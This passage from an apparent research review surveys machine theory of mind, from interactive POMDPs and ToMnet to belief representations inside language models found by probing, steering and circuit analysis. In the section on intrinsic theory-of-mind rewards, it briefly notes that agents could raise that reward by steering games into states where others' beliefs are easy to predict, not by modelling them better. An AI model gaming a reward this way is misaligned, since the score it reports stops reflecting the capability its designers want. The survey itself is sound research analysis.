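An observer who also has to act must combine inverse planning with its own planning. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) set out the standard framework for this, the interactive POMDP, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) described earlier by making the agent uncertain about a pair (s, m), where s is the physical state and m is a model of the other agent. Simple models give only the frequency of each action. "Intentional" models include the other agent's beliefs, preferences and abilities, along with the assumption that it acts rationally on them.

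Let i be the agent doing the modelling and j the other agent. After acting and observing, i updates its belief b as follows:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · Pr(a_j | m) · T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) · O(o_i | s′, a_i, a_j) · Pr(m′ | m, a_i, a_j, s′)

The sum runs over earlier states, earlier models and j's possible actions. From left to right, i starts from its old belief, predicts what j did, predicts how the world changed, and checks the result against its own observation. The last term covers what j probably observed and how that changed j's beliefs. This framework needs no special treatment for false beliefs. If Anne moves the marble while Sally is out of the room, s changes but Sally observes nothing, so the belief inside m stays the same.

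Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can directly read or alter another's mind, so the only way to change Sally's belief is to change something she can observe.

They illustrate the benefit with a game in which opening one door wins 10 points and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and lets a player hear a growl, which indicates the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. A player who assumes the other acts at random, opening each door 10% of the time, is 95% sure after two growls from the left that the tiger is there, because it might have moved between growls. A player who models the other's reasoning can work out that a sensible opponent who started with no information will listen twice, since opening a door with no information loses 45 points on average and opening one after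 a single growl still loses 6.5. The tiger has therefore stayed put, so the same two growls justify 97% confidence.

Nesting makes planning computationally demanding. If j also models i, then m contains a model of i, which may contain a model of j, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a chosen depth. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent also models level-0 agents, and a level-2 agent can model level-1 agents as well. With at most M models at each level, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary planning problems. Ten models and three levels give about a thousand such problems, and even one can be too hard to solve exactly. Zeng and Doshi merge models that predict the same behaviour, which reduces M but doesn't change the exponent.

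An agent that cuts off the recursion can also fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does. The program cannot do the inference first and the planning afterwards either. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) points out that inferring j's beliefs from j's actions requires working out how j plans, while planning requires inference. For these reasons researchers mostly use approximations, such as the sampling methods of *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) or neural networks that learn to make the inferences directly.

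### ToMnet

The best-known network of that kind is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*. It watches other agents in small grid worlds and predicts what they will do. It has three parts, which learn together:

- The character network reads an agent's behaviour in past episodes and condenses it into a list of numbers that describes this particular agent.
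- The mental state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with that description, and produces a second list.
- The prediction network takes both lists and the current state of the grid, and predicts the agent's next move, which object it will pick up and where it will spend its time.

ToMnet learns to predict other agents' behaviour, with their actual behaviour as labels, and receives no reward. Each training example may involve a different agent, so the network has to learn to characterise an unfamiliar agent from a few observations. In one experiment, a fifth of the agents were penalised so heavily for moving that they usually took the nearest object. After observing an agent make a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for orange from anywhere in a new grid. It predicted that another agent, which had taken a short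 path to a green object, would generally take something nearby.

For the false-belief test, the observed agents had to reach a star before collecting their favourite object. They had memory but could see only a five-by-five window around themselves. When an agent reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would swap places. If the swap happened outside its window, the agent carried on as if nothing had changed. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others.

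They then built a version of the Sally–Anne test. An agent sees its favourite object, walks away to the star, and the objects swap. If the swap took place within two squares of the agent, where the agent could see it, the agent became much less likely to go back. If it took place further away, the agent's next move didn't change. ToMnet predicted both patterns, even though its input included every swap. Across naturally occurring episodes, its predictions separated near and distant swaps less sharply than the agents' behaviour did, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect an agent. It also predicted that agents would eventually correct their course after a swap they had missed.

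In this test, a swap is visible exactly when it falls inside a square window, so the rule "changes more than two squares away don't affect the next move" gives the right answer without any record of what the agent believes. Aru and colleagues suggested this kind of shortcut for such tests. It could explain why ToMnet produced qualitatively the same predictions even when its training contained no swaps, which Rabinowitz and colleagues found the most surprising result of all. The network may have learned that agents act on remembered views, or it may have learned only that distant objects have little influence on the next step.

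A further experiment makes it less plausible that ToMnet's predictions came from a fixed distance rule. The researchers mixed agents with different fields of view, so ToMnet had to infer how far each agent could see from its past behaviour. It predicted that agents with a wider view would respond to more distant swaps. This is perspective-taking in the narrow sense, and it goes beyond what the probes found in the food task, where every dominant agent had the same field of view.

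Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained the observed agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. ToMnet predicted false beliefs more often for agents with a narrower field of view. Here "belief" means another agent's possibly mistaken picture of the world. But the reports were an extra output that didn't affect the agents' behaviour, and ToMnet needed them as training labels. The researchers doubt that this approach will scale, because nobody has such direct access to other people's beliefs, and no system can predict beliefs about everything.

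ToMnet also has a much easier task than Sally's partner. It sees the whole grid, never acts, and never has to decide whether learning what someone believes is worth the effort. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge the first two limits, and don't credit the result to their architecture, which they call very straightforward. The training objective probably matters more. A wrong prediction about Sally always increases ToMnet's error, even when the same mistake wouldn't lower a reward-trained agent's reward.

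### Labels or a belief channel

The numbers in ToMnet's internal representations aren't labelled, so a researcher can't directly change a belief. Doering and colleagues designed their network so that a researcher can. Each simulated pedestrian has preferences among six kinds of place. All 24 places are open, but each pedestrian believes that up to five are closed, and these false beliefs never change during a walk. The network takes as input ten of a pedestrian's past walks, five recent walks, and the current walk so far. It estimates the pedestrian's desires and beliefs, then predicts the destination using only those two estimates and the current walk.

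During training, the network receives the pedestrians' actual desires and beliefs as labels. To test whether these labels alone explained any improvement, Doering and colleagues trained a second network on the same labels but let it use all its internal activity to predict the destination. A third network had no mental-state labels. The table gives the percentage of destinations predicted correctly after a complete walk, for pedestrians with combinations of false beliefs that never occurred in training.

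| Network | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| No mental-state labels | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| Labels, destination predicted from all activity | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| Labels, destination predicted through beliefs and desires | 51.9 | 55.9 |

Labels alone added about two or three points, while making the network predict through its estimates of pedestrians' beliefs and desires added another eight to eleven. The useful part was the estimate of what pedestrians want, so these gains don't strongly support an explicit belief model. A version with only the desire estimate came within one percentage point of the full model on the standard tests, while a version with only the belief estimate did much worse.

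The belief estimates were also poor. They were right for 76% of places, but mostly because the pedestrians believed most places were open. The network scored 33 out of 100 on detecting places believed closed, where always answering "open" scores 0. Consistent with this, the interventions on beliefs had much less effect than those on desires. Replacing the estimated desires with those of someone who wanted a different kind of place raised the probability of such places by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the version of the test. Marking the true destination as "believed closed" lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Only the effect for new pedestrians remained clear after the researchers accounted for repeated walks by the same pedestrian.

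False beliefs were rare in this simulation, and a pedestrian's path often revealed the destination, so learning about beliefs would have done little to improve performance, even for a network with an explicit place to store them.

### Keeping track of who knows what

Agents that act have to divide their effort between modelling others and pursuing a reward. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022), three or four agents move around a grid and collect pieces of information by talking. Each agent sees the whole grid but hears only its immediate neighbours. An agent gets a reward for telling others something they don't know, so it needs to remember who has heard what. Once an agent has every piece, it can visit its own base to collect a large reward. It then forgets everything it learned from others and starts again.

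Sclar and colleagues gave each agent a table of who knows what, with a row for each piece of information and a column for each agent. Most of the rules for updating it are hand-written. When an agent speaks, it records that everyone within earshot now knows what it said. When it hears another agent speak, it records that everyone near that speaker knows what was said. When it sees an agent that has every piece step on its base, it erases what that agent learned from others. An agent can't hear what two agents out of earshot tell each other, so the system has to estimate it. One version assumes that they said nothing, another assumes that they said whatever was most useful, and a third trains a small network to guess.

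The researchers compared these versions with MADDPG (a standard algorithm without memory), MADDPG with a recurrent memory, and an "oracle" that receives every agent's true knowledge. The table shows average reward per agent in three of their twelve settings.

| Agent | 3 agents, small grid, 9 pieces | 3 agents, large grid, 9 pieces | 4 agents, small grid, 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 15 | 11 | 34 |
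| Recurrent memory | 18 | 20 | 30 |
| Table, assumes silence | 33 | 14 | 40 |
| Table, assumes useful talk | 34 | 14 | 34 |
| Table, learned guesses | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| Oracle | 41 | 41 | 70 |

Across all settings, the best version with a table scored 42% more on average than the recurrent agent. Sclar and colleagues attribute the improvement to modelling others' mental states, but two other explanations are hard to exclude. First, the table includes a column for the agent itself, and a system without memory can't remember which pieces it knows, so part of the improvement may come from a reliable record of its own knowledge. An agent with only that column would have been a useful control. Second, the table spares the agent from learning the update rules, which the recurrent agent must discover by trial and error. The versions with a table differ most clearly in how they treat conversations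 nobody overheard, where an agent has to infer something about others. Learned guesses did worst there.

The researchers also set up test positions. In one, an agent should anticipate where a second agent will go to find a third, which they classify as second-order theory of mind (reasoning about what one agent thinks about another). The agents passed about 75% of the time, but the agent without memory passed 74% of the time and the oracle 76%, so passing is weak evidence that an agent tracks what others know. In a simpler test on the small grid, which only required an agent to remember what it had heard, the oracle moved the wrong way every time, even though it had the relevant information. A failure in these tests may therefore reflect poor planning instead of a poor model of others.

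The table represents whether an agent has or lacks each piece of information. No piece is ever false, so a colleague can't hold a false belief about the world, although the learner can be wrong about what a colleague knows.

### Hidden inventories and beliefs about beliefs

Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish estimating hidden information from estimating another agent's beliefs. In their main game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, two players walk around collecting the three kinds of item. Each player's collection is private, and the best response is to collect whatever beats the opponent's. A "zeroth-order" agent learns to estimate the hidden collections, and a "first-order" agent also learns to estimate what the opponent believes about those collections.

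To train the first-order part, the program runs the opponent's record of a finished game through the learner's own belief network. The output is what the learner would have believed if it had seen what the opponent saw. The program then trains the learner to predict this output from the learner's own record alone. This method avoids assuming that the opponent knows what the learner knows, but it still assumes that the opponent draws the same conclusions from the same evidence.

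A belief is a spread of probabilities, and Moreno and colleagues use their own tiger game to show why one sample of it can be too little to learn from. A first player listens at two doors and half the time hears a growl that reveals where the tiger is. A second player hears whether there was a growl but not which door it came from, and has to predict whether the first player will open a door or listen again. Suppose the second player learns from one sample of the first player's belief in each round. That sample is "left" half the time and "right" half the time whether or not there was a growl, so the second player learns nothing from it. With ten samples per round, the second player can tell whether the first player knows where the tiger is. All ten samples agree after a growl, while after silence the chance that all ten are "left" is about one in a thousand. In the experiment, agents with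 ten samples solved the game and agents with one failed badly.

In the collecting game, both kinds of belief agent clearly outperformed an agent that had the same architecture but used all of it to earn reward. That agent had more trainable parameters for choosing actions, so the belief agents' advantage did not come from a larger network. The belief agents had privileged information in training, namely the true collections and the opponents' records. But an agent trained to predict the opponent's observations and actions also had privileged information, and it did poorly. The belief agents benefited from a label that identified the strategically important fact.

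The first-order agents also beat the zeroth-order ones, which is better evidence that modelling a belief helps. When Moreno and colleagues reduced the ten samples to one, the first-order agents lost their advantage, even though they still trained on the opponents' records. Access to those records was therefore not enough, and the agents also needed a representation that could distinguish what an opponent was sure of from what it was unsure of. Neither game isolates false belief, though, because the first player in the tiger game sometimes lacks information but never believes something false.

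### Predicting beliefs as a source of reward

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues rewarded agents directly for theory of mind, instead of relying, as is usual, on the task to produce it. In their game, a team of "good" agents and one adversary move around two landmarks, one of which is the target. The good agents receive a clue about which landmark is the target, while the adversary has to work it out by watching them. The good agents' goal is to stay close to the target without giving it away.

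Each agent's network has a layer that estimates facts about the game, such as which landmark is the target. Training gives this layer the true answers. A second part predicts the same layer in every other agent, starting from the agent's own belief and adding a learned correction. If everyone agreed, the correction would be zero, so it has to carry any difference between minds. The agent then maximises

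r = r_task + λ · r_ToM

where r_ToM is minus the error in its predictions of others' beliefs, and λ sets how much that counts. The table shows average task performance over five training runs.

| What the agents learn | Good agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| All estimate the facts | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Good agents also predict others' beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary also predicts others' beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

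Whichever side received the extra reward did better, and its opponent did worse. The second row helps separate the explanations, because adding true labels about the game changed little on its own. Performance improved when agents also had to predict other agents' beliefs. But this required access to those agents' belief layers during training, and the comparison doesn't include a bonus for predicting something else, such as where the others will move next. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary. They come from one simple environment, use the best settings for each method, and test each side against the opponents it trained with. A test against unfamiliar opponents would be useful, because extra prediction tasks helped Ruhdorfer's self-play agents when they were paired with copies of themselves but hurt them when they were paired with strangers.

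The adversary in this game has beliefs in the full sense, because it can be wrong about the target, and the good agents benefit when it is. The rewards don't show how well the agents predicted such mistakes, because an agent that always assumed the adversary knew the truth would still predict well whenever the adversary was right. An agent can earn the extra reward by learning to predict others' beliefs or, as the designers also intended, by steering the game into situations where those beliefs are easy to predict. In the second case, a higher score needn't mean a better model.

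### EpiAgent

All the systems that learned belief estimates so far needed labels that would be unavailable outside a simulation. *EpiAgent* (2026) removes that requirement for agents built on a language model. At each turn, the agent first writes a hypothesis about its opponent's private information and then chooses an action with that hypothesis in view. Let h be the history of the game, z the agent's own private information, and ẑ the hypothesis about the opponent. With b for the belief step and μ for the planning step, the agent's policy is

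π(a | h, z) = Σ_ẑ b(ẑ | h, z) · μ(a | h, z, ẑ)

Each step depends on the other. The planner needs good hypotheses, and the belief step learns from games that the planner's actions produce. *EpiAgent* expresses this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

maximise J_planning(μ, b*(μ)) over μ, where b*(μ) maximises J_belief(b, μ) over b

The inner level finds the best belief step for a given planner. The outer level looks for the planner that does best when paired with its own best belief step. Training approximates this by alternating ten rounds of updates to the belief step with ten to the planning step, for about 120 rounds in all. The agent plays against a copy of itself throughout. One language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, performs both steps with the same weights, so the belief step adds no parameters.

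The planning step earns the game's reward plus a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. The belief step earns

r = log p(o′ | h, a, z, ẑ)

where o′ is what the agent observes next, such as the opponent's reply. After the reply arrives, the program asks the language model how probable that reply would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a seller makes a large concession, and the model gives this a probability of 0.6 if the seller is in a hurry and 0.1 if the seller is patient. The hypothesis "in a hurry" then earns −0.5 and "patient" earns −2.3. (The real calculation also adjusts for the length of the reply.) These probabilities play the same part as 0.9 and 0.2 in the example of the keys, except that a language model supplies them and nobody ever tells the agent the right answer.

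Rewarding hypotheses this way doesn't quite reproduce Bayes' rule. The expected reward is an average over the hypotheses the belief step proposes, so the step does best by always proposing the one with the highest expected score. To express its uncertainty, an observer who is 82% sure the keys are in the drawer should still say "bag" 18% of the time, but this reward favours saying "drawer" every time. Good guesses may be enough for these games, but failing to express uncertainty would be a handicap where it matters how sure the observer is.

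In the first game, a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of an item. Each has a private target price and a limit, and scores 1 for a deal at the target and 0 for a deal at the limit or no deal. The second game is Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. The players play five rounds, and the winner earns 1 and the loser −1. In both games, a prompt secretly assigns each player a persona. Bargainers are patient, balanced or urgent, and poker players are balanced, aggressive, conservative or "calling stations", who rarely fold.

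The most informative comparison is with ReAct+RL, the same language model trained by the same reinforcement learning method for the same number of rounds. It reasons before it acts but has no separate belief step. Beating the agents that were only prompted is less impressive, because when playing second they made illegal moves in 23% to 55% of poker games and lost 3 points each time. The table shows average rewards against the same five opponents. The ablation, which keeps the belief step but trains only the planning step, covers one role in each game.

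| Agent | Buyer | Seller | Poker, playing second | Poker, playing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct+RL | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Belief step present but untrained | not reported | 0.20 | not reported | 0.03 |
| EpiAgent | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

EpiAgent scored highest in every role. With an untrained belief step (middle row), the agent did slightly worse than ReAct+RL, which has no belief step. The gain appeared only when training rewarded the hypotheses for predicting what happened next. It also depended on how often training switched steps. Against a ReAct opponent in poker, EpiAgent earned 0.18 when training switched every ten rounds, but only 0.04 when it switched every five or fifteen. ReAct+RL earned 0.11 against that opponent.

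The hypotheses named the opponent's true persona more often as training went on. To test whether the planner used them, the researchers replaced the trained agent's hypothesis with either a random persona or the true one. The table shows rewards against the ReAct opponent, with ReAct+RL for comparison.

| Hypothesis given to the planner | Buyer | Seller | Poker, playing second | Poker, playing first |
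|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random persona | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| EpiAgent's own | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| True persona | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| No belief step (ReAct+RL) | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Changing the hypothesis changed the agent's results, which is the kind of causal evidence that most of the probing studies lacked. Better hypotheses gave better results in every role. In three of the four roles, the agent's own hypotheses produced between 72% and 80% of the difference in results between random and true personas. In the seller role they produced only 23%, so most of the agent's success there came from something else. With random hypotheses, the agent did worse than ReAct+RL in three roles, an example of Beaumaster and Schrater's warning that acting on wrong inferences can be worse than ignoring other agents.

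EpiAgent was trained without true labels, but it had two other kinds of help. Its prompt lists the possible personas and describes how each behaves, so the belief step chooses among a few known types instead of working out what kinds of opponent exist. The model that estimates the likelihood of a reply also generates the opponent's replies during training. The test opponents used different prompts or training but started from the same language model. An opponent built on another model, or a person, would be a harder test of whether the agent can interpret behaviour unlike its own.

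A persona is also very different from Sally's belief about the marble. In poker, the belief step guesses the opponent's style of play rather than their card. A style of play is closer to a habit or a preference, like the working speeds in Overcooked or the opponents' habits in the prisoner's dilemma. The calling station comes nearest to an exception, because its description includes a belief that opponents are usually bluffing, which may well be false. But EpiAgent can exploit such a player by predicting that it will call, without representing why.

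Poker does involve false beliefs. A player who bluffs with the jack wants an opponent holding the queen to believe that the bluffer has the king, which the bluffer knows would be false. Predicting whether the bluff will work means estimating what the opponent believes about the bluffer's card. *EpiAgent* covers only beliefs about opponents' private information and leaves beliefs about beliefs to future work.

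## Inside language models: belief representations learned from predicting text

EpiAgent could work from short descriptions of its opponents because its language model had already trained on a huge amount of text about people. In that first stage of training, the model has no co-player. It predicts the next token of a finished text, and its predictions don't change what comes next. But people wrote the text, largely about other people, whose words and actions depend on what they believe. Language models are therefore the hardest case for the claim that training for performance leaves a system without any representation of others' perspectives. If training without other agents teaches a system nothing about them, a language model should have no representation of anyone's beliefs after this stage.

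### What next-word prediction rewards

Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p is the model's probability for that token, given the tokens before it. Suppose Sally doesn't see the marble being moved from the basket, and the story continues "Sally looks in the". A model that gives "basket" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 on that word, while a model that tracks only the marble's location and gives "basket" 0.1 has a loss of 2.3.

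Such words may be rare. If one word in a million depends on a false belief in this way, tracking beliefs lowers the average loss by only about 0.000002 per word. The two-box learner faced a similar problem when its partner seldom looked through the window. But a trillion words of training text would contain a million such cases. Writers also have a reason to mention false beliefs, since plots, jokes and accident reports often depend on them.

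Text also offers shortcuts, because it often states a belief outright, and the word "thinks" hints that what follows may be false. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for both sensitivity to this hint and the harder skill of inferring a character's belief from whether they saw an object move. In each of the 192 passages, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either present or absent. The passage breaks off at "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives the two places. They varied which place was mentioned first and last, so a model can't succeed by always repeating the latest one.

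In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, the average model 56.4%, and people 82.7%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points. Instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests, made no significant difference, and a base model, which lacks that training, shared the top score.

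Both people and models chose the original place more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the effect was about as large in people as in the average model. A model can learn this from how writers use the word "thinks". However, whether the character saw the move affected people's choices more than those of any of the models. By predicting text, these fairly small models had therefore learned the verbal hint as well as people know it, but they had not learned as well how the answer depends on what the character saw.

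### Reading a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) first looked inside the network in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement about the pitcher. The statement could be true, believed by Noor, both or neither.

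| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | True in fact and for Noor | True in fact, false for Noor |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | False in fact and for Noor | False in fact, true for Noor |

They ran Mistral-7B-Instruct on these texts and recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Linear probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was actually true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

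This success is harder to explain away than the probe results from the landmark game. Let t be 1 if the statement is true in fact and 0 otherwise, and let v be 1 if Noor saw the swap and 0 otherwise. A linear probe with access only to t and v would compute a·t + b·v + c and answer "Noor believes it" when the result is positive. To be right in all four cases, it needs

a + b + c > 0 and c > 0, but a + c < 0 and b + c < 0

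Adding the first pair gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the second pair gives a + b + 2c < 0, so no such probe exists. The network must have combined the two facts before the probe read them.

Results from *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* make it unlikely that large networks do some of this combining just by accident. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) ran probes on 12 models of different sizes from two families, Pythia and Llama-2. Even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, a probe could read the facts with 95% accuracy. For the character's belief, accuracy was only about 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, but around 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, which is similar in size but had trained on nearly seven times as much text.

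Bortoletto and colleagues added two controls. When they shuffled the labels, their probes fell to chance, so the probes were not memorising examples. When they reduced each model's activity to a few main patterns, the probes kept most of their accuracy. They conclude that the representations are structured and not the result of spurious correlations. The controls don't fully support this conclusion, because the same sentence determines the answer in every pair of stories. A network could pass both controls by reversing the truth value whenever a phrase like "does not see" appeared, without any general grasp of how people come to know things.

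The model's representation of the character's belief was also fragile. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or adding an irrelevant statement from another story, generally made the belief harder to read. Even a note that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have helped, generally lowered accuracy. Spelling out the character's initial belief did help, but it also gave away part of the answer. The facts stayed readable throughout, at about 95% accuracy or better, and they became readable in the earliest layers, while the character's belief appeared only in the middle ones. A training objective that almost always rewards knowing the facts, but only occasionally rewards knowing who missed them, could well produce this difference.

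### Beliefs that a model encodes but does not express

Mistral usually answered questions about Noor's belief wrongly when she missed the swap, even though some of its heads encoded that belief. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve such answers by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity while it answers. They took most of their patterns from the probes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the character's belief.

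| Direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 64 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 65 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 63 |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84 | 49 | 66.5 |
| Towards "true for the character, false in fact" | 85 | 66 | 75.5 |

The third row shows why probe results need caution. The direction that best revealed the character's belief had almost no effect on the answers, and only a direction that contrasted her belief with the facts had a large effect.

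A bias towards the out-of-date answer can't alone explain why the last push raised Mistral's average from 64% to 75.5%, because a model that ignores what the character saw averages 50% over the two versions, whichever answer it favours. The push is the same in both versions, so it contains no information about whether she saw the change. The improvement must therefore come from information that Mistral already had and wasn't using well. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the average rose from 60% to 68.5%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%.

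Bortoletto and colleagues got larger gains with a simpler method. They recorded a model's activity with the right answer and with the wrong answer, averaged the difference over many stories, and added that average to the model's activity while it answered new questions. Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy rose from 84% to 97% when the character saw the change, and from 56% to 94% when the character missed it. Adding the same average also helped on other tasks, such as inferring a character's beliefs from their actions.

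They interpret this pattern as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. It may be less specific, because it comes from the difference between right and wrong answers. It also helped when the character's beliefs did not differ from the model's, including in control stories where the event changes nothing relevant. A direction that made the model answer more carefully would have the same effect. Under either interpretation, the models had more information about the characters than their answers showed, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model does not represent the belief.

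### How a model finds the answer

Probes and steering show that the information is present and affects the answers, but they don't show how the network gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out this process for one kind of story in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. According to the instructions, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe.

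The mechanism depends on how attention heads choose which earlier word to copy from. The weight that a head at word t puts on an earlier word s is proportional to

exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where q_t is a list of numbers called the query, computed from the activity at t. The corresponding list at s is the key, k_s, and d is the length of each list. The head copies most from the word whose key best matches the query. In a lookback, the network has placed a copy of the same label in both places. The copy at the earlier word works as an address and the copy at the later word as a pointer to it.

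Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer emerges as follows:

1. The network labels people and things by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second. By layer 34, the words for them carry these labels.
2. In layers 33–38, the word "beer" carries the pair "first character, first object" along with its own label, "first drink". The word "coffee" carries "second character, second object" and "second drink".
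3. "Carla" and "cup" in the question pick up their labels from the story. The network copies these to the final token, where it has to produce the answer.
4. An attention head matches that pair of labels to the pair stored at "coffee", and retrieves "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
5. The final token holds "second drink" until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second match finds the word with that label and fetches "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

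If the question is instead what Bob believes the cup contains, neither drink is labelled with the pair "first character, second object", and the right answer is "unknown". Storing addresses also suits a network that reads from left to right. It processes each fact before it reaches the question, so it stores the fact under labels that many questions could use.

The best evidence for this account is an intervention that made the model give an answer it had given in neither original run. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on the story above, where the right answer was "coffee", and on a second story with the order reversed and new drinks, where the right answer was the first drink, "tea". They then copied the activity at the final token from the second run into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently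 answered "beer". At that stage the final token evidently held "first drink" rather than the word "tea", so the model looked up the first drink in the first story, which was "beer".

Another experiment swapped the activity at the two drink words, using a version of the story with its sentences in the opposite order. In layers 33–38, this swapped the stored labels but not the drinks, and the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", as the account predicts.

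### Adding what a character can see

The researchers then added two sentences to the story, one saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions and the other that Carla can't observe Bob's, so Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates a label at the sentence about seeing, keeps one copy there, and passes another to the words of the question. A third lookback matches the copies and retrieves information about the person Bob can see.

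To test this, Prakash and colleagues took a story where the character could not see and copied in activity from one where the character could. This should change the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying only the activity for the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10–23, and copying only the activity for the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those layers, neither worked alone, but copying both did. This is what should happen if the model matches two copies of a label, because changing only one makes the match fail. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the lookback retrieves the observed character's label, which would let the model search Carla's entries when answering about Bob.

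They found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose the three models because each scored above 80% on the task, and analysed only stories that the model got right, so their account covers only how the models succeed. In stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models succeeded when no character could see another, but none reliably succeeded when characters could see one another.

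None of the Bob and Carla stories contains a false belief. Bob is right about the bottle, and he is either right about the cup or has no belief about it. The experiments therefore show how a model separates what one character knows from what another knows, which is most of perspective-taking in the narrow sense. Prakash and colleagues have preliminary evidence on false beliefs from stories like Noor's. Similar interventions worked in similar layers, which suggests that the model uses the same method, but the labels occupied different patterns of activity.

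### What instruction tuning adds

All three models had further training after text prediction, so it is unclear where the ability came from. Prakash and colleagues also tested some base models on the same task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Nobody can see: base | Nobody can see: tuned | Seeing specified: base | Seeing specified: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 34.9 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
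| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 72.2 | 29.3 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0 | 94.8 | 6.1 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.5 | 96.2 | 43.3 | 91.2 |

Tuning greatly improved both Qwen models' results, at least when the story specified who could see whom. But the prompt consists of six numbered rules, including one to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. A base model has only learned to continue texts, so it may fail this test because it doesn't follow the rules, even if it represents what the character believes. Trott and colleagues avoided this problem by having models complete a sentence, and found no significant benefit from tuning.

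The probes of Bortoletto and colleagues don't require a model to follow instructions either, yet they did show a benefit from tuning. It raised their accuracy for the character's belief by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B, but only marginally in Llama-2-70B. A tuned model may be more inclined to judge a statement as true or false when it reaches the end, which would make that judgement easier to read there. Alternatively, tuning may improve the representation itself in small models, while larger ones acquire it from text alone. Under either explanation, predicting text teaches a model something about beliefs, because the best base models did well both in the probe tests and on Trott's passages.

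### Tracking variables and modelling beliefs

A harder objection is that a lookback is not specific to beliefs. The labels a model uses to answer "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" would work equally well for "What did Carla pour into the cup?" Ordinary programs have long kept track of variables in this way, and nobody takes that as evidence that they have a theory of mind.

The most direct evidence comes from Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They used sentences in which belief and fact conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." After a few examples in the prompt, base models from three families completed "Anna thinks the cup is" correctly 90–98% of the time and "In fact the cup is" 97–100% of the time. The researchers then searched for a small part of the network's activity that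 controlled each answer.

The researchers found two mechanisms. The first is a "slot" that holds the colour. They had trained a part of the activity to control answers about Anna's belief, and it also controlled answers about the facts, with 87–95% of its full effect. The slot is therefore a general place to keep a value, so the objection is correct on this point.

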